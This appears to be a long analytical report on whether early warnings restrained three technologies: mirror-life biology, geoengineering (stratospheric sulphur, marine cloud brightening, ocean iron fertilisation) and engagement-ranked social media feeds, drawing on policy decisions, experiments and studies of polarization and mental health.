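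A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala sees a mirror version as the natural place to stop, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from success. He says it could speed up drug discovery by producing mirror peptides (short proteins) in bulk, and that it would still be far from a living cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he told the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

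The British roundtable suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA instead, which would not affect the short strands used in medicine but might restrict the use of mirror DNA for storing data. Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, prefers a few narrow red lines to a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

### Why stopping is cheap

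Suppose that banning mirror bacteria would cost $1 billion in lost research and that a release would do $10 trillion of damage. The ban would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a release by more than one in 10,000. Both figures are invented, and the second is very low for a disaster that could kill much of life on Earth.

As in the solvent example, such a calculation gives people a reason to exaggerate, but it is more persuasive here because a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little. No company depends on them, no workers would lose their jobs, and WHO thinks chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicine without them. The same calculation gives a much weaker case for banning mirror ribosomes, because a ban would do less to prevent a release and might prevent the development of useful drugs.

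Forgoing mirror organisms may get harder. The British roundtable said that chemists can't yet make some promising mirror molecules at scale, and that this is a key motive for wanting a mirror organism to use as a factory. If mirror drugs sell well, the motive will get stronger. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror life is safely contained. Expense also limits who could try to build a mirror organism. The estimated cost is half a billion dollars, and the 2019 grant was less than 1% of that, but the UN board expects progress to lower the cost and let more people attempt it.

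### Signs that the restraint is holding

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* asks whether such funders will restrict mirror biology, or require oversight of it, by the end of 2030. The answer will be easy to check, but a more demanding test is whether the public funders in the United States, China and Europe that paid for mirror biology research before 2024 adopt written bans. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests restricting funding through an existing compact among biology funders.

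Sales records for mirror DNA would also be informative if anyone collected them. The British roundtable warned that current systems for spotting biological threats can't detect mirror life because they recognise only molecules with natural handedness. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible method of detecting it. Without such a tool, outsiders would have to rely on what laboratories publish, as scientists did during the 1974 moratorium, and so could miss work done in secret.

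### Two years on

The warning has drawn attention and led to many meetings and commitments from some funders, but not to a binding rule. Some of the scientists most able to build mirror cells have given up the goal, and Adamala clearly reversed course because of the risk research. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

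The technical report argued that, if nobody raised serious concerns, well-meant research would probably lead to mirror life eventually. If that is right, the warning has already mattered. But the estimate comes from the people who gave the warning, and projects this difficult often stall anyway. The restraint may face its first real test if Zhu's ribosome works. At the National Academies workshop, the chemist Joel Schneider asked what experiment would come next.

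## Geoengineering: research restrained before any deployment

Volcanoes already cool the Earth, so there is better evidence about the effects of doing so deliberately than about mirror bacteria, whose behaviour outside a laboratory is unknown. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the upper atmosphere in 1991, and the planet was about 0.5 °C cooler the following year.

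Nobody has yet tried geoengineering on a scale that could change the climate. The warnings have therefore mostly affected research, including a plan to spray about a bathtub of water over an English airfield.

### Three proposals

The most researched proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft or balloons would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it turns into tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight back into space. The droplets last one or two years at that height, compared with about a week near the ground, so a small amount of sulphur produces a lot of cooling.

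In marine cloud brightening, ships would spray a fine mist of seawater, which dries into salt particles that drift up into low clouds. Water condenses on the particles, so the cloud has more and smaller droplets and reflects more light. The effect would be regional and would fade within days.

Iron fertilisation removes carbon dioxide instead of reflecting sunlight. In parts of the ocean, plankton have most of the nutrients they need but very little iron. Adding iron makes the plankton bloom and take up carbon, and any that sink carry it into deep water. Scientists tested this in about a dozen experiments between 1993 and 2009. The iron usually produced a bloom, but the scientists rarely saw much of the carbon reach the deep ocean.

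Reflecting sunlight is fast and looks cheap, but it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans keep getting more acidic. Removing carbon dioxide deals with the cause but takes decades.

### Crutzen's essay

Scientists have published papers on reflecting sunlight since the 1960s (Gruener 2026, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*), but most avoided the subject until 2006. That year the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for work on ozone, published an essay in favour of studying it.

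Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, starts from a dilemma. Burning fossil fuels puts about 55 million tonnes of sulphur a year into the lower atmosphere. The resulting pollution kills more than 500,000 people a year, but it also reflects sunlight, so cleaning it up saves lives and speeds up warming. He proposed moving a little of the sulphur much higher, and estimated the amount from Pinatubo:

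1. Six months after the eruption, about 6 million tonnes of sulphur were still aloft, and they reduced the energy warming the Earth by 4.5 watts per square metre. That is 0.75 watts for each million tonnes.
2. Cleaning up the pollution would add about 1.4 watts. Cancelling that takes 1.4 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.9 million tonnes aloft.
3. Because the droplets fall out within one or two years, somebody would have to add 1–2 million tonnes every year, at a cost of $25–50 billion.

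Cancelling a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 4 watts, would take 5.3 million tonnes aloft.

Crutzen wanted computer models first and then small tests in the atmosphere. He insisted that the idea must not excuse weak climate policy. He wrote that the best outcome would be emission cuts so deep that nobody needed geoengineering, but that this looked like "a pious wish". Gavin (2006), in *Geo-engineering in vogue…*, noted that the journal took the unusual step of printing other scientists' commentaries alongside the essay. According to BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur*, Crutzen thought the idea would need 20 years of intensive international research. He was 72 at the time and said it would not happen in his lifetime, which ended in 2021.

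### What could go wrong

Rainfall is the main physical worry. Evaporation depends heavily on sunlight, so spraying enough sulphur to restore an earlier temperature would leave the world somewhat drier on average than it was then, and some regions could lose much more rain than others. Rainfall over land and river flow dropped sharply in the year after Pinatubo erupted, although one burst of sulphur is a poor model of steady spraying. According to the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009), climate models at the time were not accurate enough to predict regional effects.

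Crutzen himself raised the risk to ozone. The Pinatubo eruption destroyed about 2.5% of the ozone layer, and he expected his scheme to destroy less, partly because the Montreal Protocol was already reducing the chlorine that contributes to ozone loss. He also cited the ozone hole as proof that the atmosphere can change in unexpected ways.

Crutzen counted it as an advantage that people could stop spraying at short notice and the atmosphere would recover within a few years. Critics see this as a hazard because, if greenhouse gases have built up in the meantime, the warming that the droplets were hiding comes back quickly, an effect called termination shock. If spraying hid 1 °C of warming and most of it returned within a decade, the Earth would warm at about five times the 0.2 °C per decade that Crutzen gave as a tolerable limit.

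Spraying droplets to cool the planet creates an unusual kind of lock-in, because stopping does little harm in the first year but gets more dangerous every year that emissions continue. The Royal Society warned that people might have to maintain the cooling for centuries, and wanted a credible exit plan before anyone began. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if spraying stopped, is fairly easy to avoid, because the droplets take months to fall out of the air and any of several countries could restart the spraying in that time. Their argument works well for accidents but is weaker for a war or an economic collapse that affects all those countries together.

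The third worry is conflict, because a single large country could afford to spray at the price Crutzen estimated, and it would change everybody's weather. *Who decides?* (2026), from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties. No group reached agreement on how to govern stratospheric spraying. The players exploited the vague boundary between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often overlooked the scientists in the room.

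A role-play with assigned red lines will tend to produce deadlock, so its result is only suggestive. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that a rogue player is unlikely to seize control of the climate. But in *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage, which could cause trouble even without a rogue player.

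### Principles without force

In 2009 five British academics, two of whom had helped to write the Royal Society report, drew up what became known as the Oxford Principles:

- people should regulate geoengineering as a public good
- the public should take part in decisions
- researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results
- independent experts should assess the impacts
- rules should come before deployment

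A committee of the House of Commons endorsed the principles in 2010. They bound nobody.

In March 2010 about 170 people met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, and supported research under similar principles. The organisers had borrowed the 1975 format, but this time funders could not turn the conclusions into grant conditions, because hardly any geoengineering researchers had grants. Campaigners objected that the head of the organising charity had worked for a company planning to sell carbon credits from ocean fertilisation.

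Governments went further that October, when members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity met in Japan and asked one another not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis and proper regulation. They made an exception for small studies in controlled settings. The request is an invitation with no penalties, though people often call it a moratorium. The United States has never joined the convention.

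### Iron in the Pacific

The rules on ocean geoengineering came closest to becoming law, and commercial plans sped them up. In 2007 Planktos, a company run by the American businessman Russ George, announced that it would fertilise the ocean with iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell the carbon credits. Opposition and a shortage of money ended the plan. In 2008 the members of the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, agreed to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research.

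George tried again in 2012 with the village of Old Massett in Haida Gwaii, off western Canada, which hoped to revive its salmon fishery. The village's company put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific without federal approval. Satellite images showed a large plankton bloom. Salmon catches in the region were large in the following years, but nobody had set up the comparison needed to tell whether the iron was responsible.

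The London Protocol's members expressed grave concern, and in October 2013 they amended the treaty. The amendment bans listed kinds of marine geoengineering, except for research that has been assessed, and so far the list contains only ocean fertilisation.

More than a decade later the amendment is still not in force, because two-thirds of the Protocol's members must accept it first. Britain was the first to do so, in June 2016, according to Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016). Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) reports that six of the 55 members had accepted it by January 2025, well short of the 37 needed. At that rate it would take about another half-century. When the members met later in 2025, they were still drawing up a plan to raise the number, according to the IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty.

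### Experiments

The table compares the outdoor tests that caused the most argument.

| Test | Material | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, England, planned for 2011 | About 150 litres of water | Funders' review panel | Cancelled |
| Haida Gwaii, 2012 | About 100 tonnes of iron compounds | Village vote, no federal approval | Went ahead |
| SCoPEx, planned from the mid-2010s | Up to 2 kg of mineral dust | University advisory committee | Cancelled |
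| Make Sunsets, Mexico, 2022 | A few grams of sulphur dioxide | None | Went ahead |
| SATAN, 2022 | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide | No public consultation | Went ahead |
| Alameda, California, 2024 | Sea-salt spray | Ship museum's agreement, not the council's | Stopped after it began |

The SPICE project, led by Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon to see how the hose behaved in the wind. The funders had appointed a panel to review the test before launch. In September 2011 the panel asked for more public consultation, while the ETC Group, which had campaigned on nanotechnology and synthetic biology, called for cancellation. Watson cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application on the delivery system by two people connected with the project. The laboratory and modelling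 work continued.

Harvard's SCoPEx experiment would have released a little calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, about 20 kilometres up, then flown a steerable balloon back through the plume to measure what happened. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would only have tested equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, objected that nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a postponement, and the university ended the project in March 2024 without a flight.

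A month later a University of Washington team began testing a salt-spray machine on the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. City officials learned of the test from the press and stopped it. Their consultants found no measurable danger to health, but the council voted unanimously against letting it resume. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes the vote to the researchers' failure to tell the public and local leaders well in advance, not to opposition in principle. The federation supports the research, so this is a fairly damaging admission.

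Luke Iseman, co-founder of Make Sunsets, released two weather balloons in Baja California in April 2022 without asking anyone's permission or measuring whether they reached the stratosphere. After the press found out, Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, citing the lack of notice and the 2010 biodiversity decision. That decision did eventually have some effect, though the launches involved only a few grams of gas. The company moved to the United States, where it sells unverified "cooling credits" from balloon launches, according to SRM360, a non-profit that tracks the field. A 1972 American law requires people who modify the weather to report it, but does not give the government power to stop them.

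Of the 14 outdoor experiments that SRM360 lists between 2008 and 2028, the Federation of American Scientists counts three as completed. The warnings stopped researchers who submitted to review but did little to stop people who didn't. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments required persuading only a few laboratories, whereas anyone can buy a weather balloon and try a small outdoor experiment.

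### Does talking about it weaken emission cuts?

The last warning is that the prospect of a technical fix will make people less willing to cut emissions. Economists call this moral hazard, a term originally used for insured people who take fewer precautions. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt raised it as soon as Crutzen's essay appeared, saying that people who wanted to do nothing would seize on the idea. In an interview with O'Callaghan (2026), *'It's extremely controversial'*, the climate scientist Jessica Wan suggests that this fear is a large part of why scientists avoided the subject.

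Researchers have since tested whether learning about geoengineering makes the public less willing to cut emissions, and mostly haven't found that it does. Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 Germans money in 2016 that they could keep or spend on cutting emissions. People who had first learned about stratospheric spraying spent more on cuts. Todd Cherry and colleagues asked Americans in 2021 how they would vote on a carbon tax, and learning about solar geoengineering did not reduce support. One possible reason is that people see scientists considering something so drastic as a sign of how serious the problem is.

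Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that support for cutting emissions fell when they described geoengineering as a major solution, but not when they described it more modestly.

These experiments measure what ordinary people do a few minutes after reading a paragraph. Governments and energy companies decide most emissions, and they have far more to gain from an excuse not to cut them. *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports a former Trump adviser's argument that the research might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline. He is the kind of person Schmidt described, though one adviser isn't evidence of a trend. The warning therefore looks mostly wrong about the public, but it remains plausible and almost untested for governments and energy companies.

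### The call for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann asked governments to promise never to use solar geoengineering. The group also asked them to refuse public money for developing it, ban outdoor experiments and grant no patents. Hundreds of researchers signed the appeal. They argued mainly that nobody could govern the technology fairly, since poorer countries would have little say over a decision that affected all of them. More research, they said, would therefore create pressure to deploy it without making deployment any more legitimate.

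Supporters of research reply that a lack of knowledge also carries risks. If one country starts spraying, the others will need to know how it affects them, even if they never want to use the technology. Trish Lavery, who led a project on future scenarios for ARIA, makes this point.

African environment ministers backed the non-use of solar geoengineering in 2023. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, Switzerland withdrew a proposal for an expert group on the technology because governments could not agree on the terms. No country has signed a non-use agreement.

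### State bans and chemtrails

American states have gone further than any of these bodies, largely for other reasons. Since 2023, legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills to ban solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists counts 70 bills in 29 states in the latest sessions. One passed, probably the Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026), which concerns releasing chemicals by burning fuel to affect the temperature.

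Many supporters believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the white trails behind aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals. In *State lawmakers are looking to ban non-existent 'chemtrails'*, Maruf and Miller trace the theory to the mid-1990s, about a decade before Crutzen's essay, and cite a 2017 study that found 60% of social-media discussion of geoengineering was conspiratorial. About a tenth of Americans believe the theory.

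There is direct evidence that it shaped the laws:

- Tennessee's law includes a claim that the federal government may be dispersing chemicals, as Serrano, in *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*, quotes it.
- Its sponsor believes that the spraying is already happening, according to LPM's *They see the streaks in the skies* (2025).
- Most of the bills in other states in early 2024 resembled an earlier one from Rhode Island, as CleanTechnica's *Tennessee bans geoengineering* (2024) reports, so legislators were mostly not responding to anything in their own skies.

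Conspiracy beliefs don't fully explain support for the state bans. Florida's governor backed his state's ban but not the theories about mind control, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hester and Segall also find ordinary motives, such as property rights, distrust of unaccountable companies and the wish to be asked first. Alameda's liberal council wanted to be asked first too. Committees in seven states rejected bills after scientific and environmental advisers reviewed them, SRM360 reports. On balance, chemtrail believers supplied most of the energy and wording for the bills, while some legislators who voted with them had better reasons.

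The bans owe very little to the scientists' warnings. Supporters who believe the spraying began years ago are not motivated by concern about termination shock. Florida's law makes some forms of weather modification a felony and requires public airports to report monthly on aircraft that might be equipped for it. The law cannot have prevented much, because nobody has found a violation and the state had received no applications to modify the weather in 68 years.

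*How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes the GeoFight, a campaign that uses lawsuits, donations and social media. Alaska, by contrast, is moving from a ban towards close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). Hester and Segall want states to issue permits for large outdoor releases, because a state with a total ban gives up the power to demand monitoring and disclosure.

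### British public money and Stardust

The Royal Society recommended in 2009 that Britain spend about £10 million a year for ten years on geoengineering research. The nearest equivalent came sixteen years later. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes a £56.8 million programme with 22 research teams and five outdoor experiments.

The first outdoor experiment began in January 2026 in Canada, where a team pumps seawater onto Arctic ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice. If ARIA approves, another team will electrically charge a patch of fog about the size of a football field in the winter of 2027. A British sea-spray test will not start before 2028. The only experiment in the stratosphere will send up milligrams of mineral dust in a closed container and bring all of it back.

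ARIA's rules address the complaints that ended earlier tests. Teams must consult local people, publish an independent environmental assessment and wait for an oversight committee's advice, which ARIA also publishes. They must also let other researchers use their patents free of charge, which makes sense after SPICE's trouble over a patent. The effects of every experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. These rules are close to the Oxford Principles, but now a funder enforces them.

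Stardust, a start-up founded in 2023, plans to develop its own reflective particles and sell the technology to governments. It has raised $75 million (Young, 2026), roughly as much as ARIA's whole programme. Its investors are betting that the world will soon be hot enough for governments to pay. Selling only to governments would leave the final decision with public authorities, but a company whose income depends on deployment has a reason to play down the risks. The Oxford Principles were meant to prevent this conflict of interest.

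Attitudes have loosened quickly. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026). Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the funders that restrict grants for mirror life, organised it. The two positions are consistent, because giving up geoengineering could do far more harm than giving up mirror bacteria if emissions stay high. Two former officials told Hiar (2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*) that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are also considering the technology in private.

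### Did restraint prevent a danger or only research?

Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, but it's doubtful that anyone would have by now even without the 20 years of disapproval that kept most governments and scientists away from it. Crutzen expected 20 years of intensive research to come first, and that research never happened. No existing fleet of aircraft could carry a million tonnes of sulphur a year to the right height. The evidence that restraint worked is stronger for ocean iron fertilisation, where a businessman with a ship and a customer went ahead in 2012. No one is known to have dumped iron on that scale since, although weak demand for such carbon credits may explain that as well as the rules do.

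Critics of restraint say that the warnings stopped harmless studies and left the field to private firms. The record of experiments fits this criticism fairly well. The careful projects ended while others launched balloons without permission, and a start-up now has about as much money as the largest public programme.

The warnings were only partly responsible, however. SPICE had a patent problem, and the Alameda team caused much of its own trouble. Stardust's investors are betting on rising temperatures, so they might have funded it even if SCoPEx had flown. The cancelled tests would have provided data on hoses and particles, but they wouldn't have settled the most important questions, such as what years of spraying would do to the monsoon. An experiment large enough to show that would amount to deployment. This is a severe form of the Collingridge dilemma, and only better models and close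 observation of the next big volcanic eruption are likely to ease it.

The lack of money and organisation was probably the greater loss. Gruener, whose organisation has published a list of 45 research tasks for stratospheric spraying, complains that scientists still can't say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. She blames the lack of a shared plan, since teams and funders each choose their own questions. A public programme on the scale the Royal Society recommended, run under ARIA's rules from 2010, would have been compatible with almost every warning except the call for non-use. It might have answered some of the questions that governments are now asking in private.

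### How far the warnings got

The warnings about geoengineering quickly drew attention and led to meetings, principles and several international decisions. They also changed how public researchers work. For example, a British team now needs to consult a town before it sprays seawater. So far, the warnings have changed only procedures. There was no deployment for them to prevent, and they have had little effect on the people least inclined to ask permission. The one treaty rule written to be legally binding was still 31 acceptances short of taking effect in January 2025.

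## Recommender systems: warnings that came before two decades of growth

Billions of people use recommender systems. Amazon had one by the late 1990s, and the large social networks adopted them in the 2010s. The first careful warning that the internet might let people sort themselves into isolated groups came in 1996, when there was hardly anything to regulate.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

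Engagement is anything a person does with a post that a company can count, such as liking it, commenting on it, sharing it or watching it to the end. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how feeds use engagement in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*:

1. The software cuts the available posts down to a few hundred.
2. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it and so on, mostly from how similar people have treated similar posts.
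3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest totals first, with some adjustments, for instance to add variety.

In 2023 Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to publish its formula, which works this way (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*).

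Changing the weights can reverse the order of a feed. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare as worth 30 likes and put comments in the same category. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 likes and kept the weight of comments high. The table applies these weights to three invented posts, leaving comments at 30 for both years for simplicity. The percentages are the chances that a particular user will respond.

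| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score if all weights are 1 | Score with 2018 weights | Score with 2020 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Political insult | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| Health rumour | 4% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.09 | 1.39 | 0.25 |

For example, the insult's score in 2018 is 0.05 + (30 × 0.03) + (30 × 0.02) = 1.55. The photo drops from first place to last under the 2018 weights, although this user is four times as likely to like it as the insult. Under the 2020 weights, the rumour ranks last but the insult still ranks first. Narayanan thinks something like this may really have happened, because divisive posts reliably get comments.

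Ranking by engagement can promote insults even if no engineer prefers them. Companies rank this way because every post gives them immediate feedback and because they sell their users' attention to advertisers, according to another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

In *Electronic Communities*, the MIT researchers van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1996) modelled how people choose their contacts when distance stops mattering. Someone with time for ten conversations a week used to have them with whoever was nearby. Online, the same person can find ten people with identical interests and screen out everybody else, but people who look for variety can find more of it too. In the model, better search could therefore unite people or "balkanize" them, depending on what they wanted, and the paper said that policy could affect which happened.

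The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the warning famous. In *Republic.com* (2001), he imagined the "Daily Me", a newspaper with only your own teams, your own issues and opinions you already hold. He worried about group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. According to Sunstein's *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, researchers had found it in over a dozen countries. His remedies included links between websites with opposing views.

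Jacobs, in *Different Media*, replied that the danger was somewhat overstated. The typical user spent about ten hours a month online, and many people who set up personalised pages also visited general portals. That was a fair answer then, but it depended on how little time people spent online. By Narayanan's account, people now spend several hours a day with social media algorithms.

Sunstein mostly feared that people would do the filtering themselves. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the campaigner Eli Pariser warned that software was doing it for them without their consent. He had noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed because he clicked on their links less often.

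From 2016 more of the warnings came from people who had worked for the companies, and they were about different harms. Tristan Harris, who had been a design ethicist at Google, argued that apps were built to capture attention people did not want to give. In 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said the site exploited a weakness in human psychology. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, built a program to track the site's recommendations and told the *Guardian* in 2018 that they favoured sensational and conspiratorial videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar argument about YouTube in the *New York Times* that year.

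### Did the predicted harm arrive?

The best data on filter bubbles cover every active adult Facebook user in the United States in mid-2020. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, estimated the political leaning of users and of the friends, pages and groups whose posts they saw. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning.

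This is lopsided, but it isn't a bubble, since only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. But Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the country, so a fifth is more than 45 million people. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so most of these like-minded sources were probably sharing family news and recipes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube have also found little evidence of filter bubbles.

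The early warnings were right that people would gather with others like themselves, but mostly wrong that they would stop seeing anything else. The later warnings were closer to the problems that regulators and courts now deal with, which are feeds that reward hostility and feeds that people find hard to put down. Posts that insult the other side get more engagement, and there is fairly good evidence that they reach more people as a result. It has been much harder to establish whether this makes people themselves more hostile.

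### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and published whatever they found. Most of the experiments lasted about three months.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced the amount of content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. The researchers detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, including affective polarization (liking your own party and disliking the other).

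Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes did not change significantly. Attitudes also did not change significantly in two further experiments, which removed reshared posts and political adverts.

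These results count against Sunstein's remedy as well as his diagnosis. If a government had acted on *Republic.com* and made websites mix their audiences, it might well have changed what people read but not their opinions.

The most specific criticism of these studies comes from Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to suppress false claims of voter fraud, so the comparison group in Guess and colleagues' experiment had a feed with less misinformation than usual. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period. This undermines the finding that the ranked feed protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the null result on polarization, which also appeared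 in the other experiments.

Meta and the journal *Science* also disagreed about the presentation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Meta wanted a question mark added to imply that the matter was unsettled, while *Science* considered its presentation fair.

A broader problem is that the experiments changed feeds for people who had used Facebook for years, while politicians, journalists and users' friends kept posting to suit the old ranking. If ranked feeds have made public life nastier, the comparison group was affected too, so comparing the two groups would not measure that harm.

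### Experiments on X and other platforms

Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without a platform's permission. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The effects depended on which feed people had used before the experiment.

| | Moved from chronological to ranked feed | Moved from ranked to chronological feed |
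|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | Up 4.7 percentage points | No significant change |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | Up 5.5 points | No significant change |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | Up 7.4 points | No significant change |
| Hostility between parties | No significant change | No significant change |

The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. When someone turned the ranking off, they still followed those accounts and kept seeing the posts, a small example of lock-in. This helps explain why the Meta experiments, which only tested switching the algorithm off, found no effect. Only about 1,200 people in the study started on the chronological feed, which they had chosen over the default, so other users might react differently.

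Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X for ten days. Showing posts hostile to the other party lower in the feed made people feel about two degrees warmer towards that party on a 100-degree scale, and showing them higher had the opposite effect.

The largest test of better feeds is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some feeds favoured compassionate or carefully reasoned posts, others added reliable news, and others showed posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. Taken together, the new feeds:

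- cut the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, or roughly two and a half years of the usual increase
- reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased time on X by 19 seconds
- slightly worsened people's reports of their experience online
- had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence

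This result is weak on its own. The researchers measured ten outcomes, and even if none had really changed, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual statistical test. Its agreement with Piccardi's experiment makes it more believable.

The new experiment is also consistent with the null results from 2020. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ), and the effect in the new experiment was 0.027. Feeds seem to have a small effect on political hostility that the earlier studies were too small to detect.

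The effect might be larger if a whole platform changed. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and politicians had no reason to post differently for a few thousand volunteers. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) is an attempt to model how rankings and audiences change each other over time. Until a platform tries the change, a larger effect remains a reasonable guess.

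### Young people's mental health

None of the early warnings was mainly about children. Harm to children is now the most politically influential concern, and the evidence on it is mixed.

Depression and anxiety among teenagers rose in the United States and several other countries from the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are a major cause. His critics reply that teenagers who use social media heavily are only slightly more unhappy on average than those who don't, and that unhappy teenagers may go online more.

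Experiments avoid that problem, though most have studied adults. Before the 2020 election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, in two trials with about 35,000 participants in total. Leaving the platforms had a real but small effect on people's emotional state, improving it by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Their study is some of the best evidence that social networks can harm young people. Because Facebook had no ranked feed at the time, the study also suggests that ranking isn't the only cause of harm.

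Official reviewers have read the evidence differently. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude social media was safe enough for children. That December a National Academies committee found that the research did not show social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. Both statements can be true, because a feed could seriously harm a minority, such as girls with eating disorders, while hardly changing average health. There seems to be no large published experiment that randomly assigned teenagers to different feed rankings and measured their health, although the companies could easily run one.

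### What Facebook knew

Facebook's own staff gave some of the most precise warnings. In a 2016 internal presentation, they reported that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups.

From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, according to internal documents reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). One employee warned that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (The Week, *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*).

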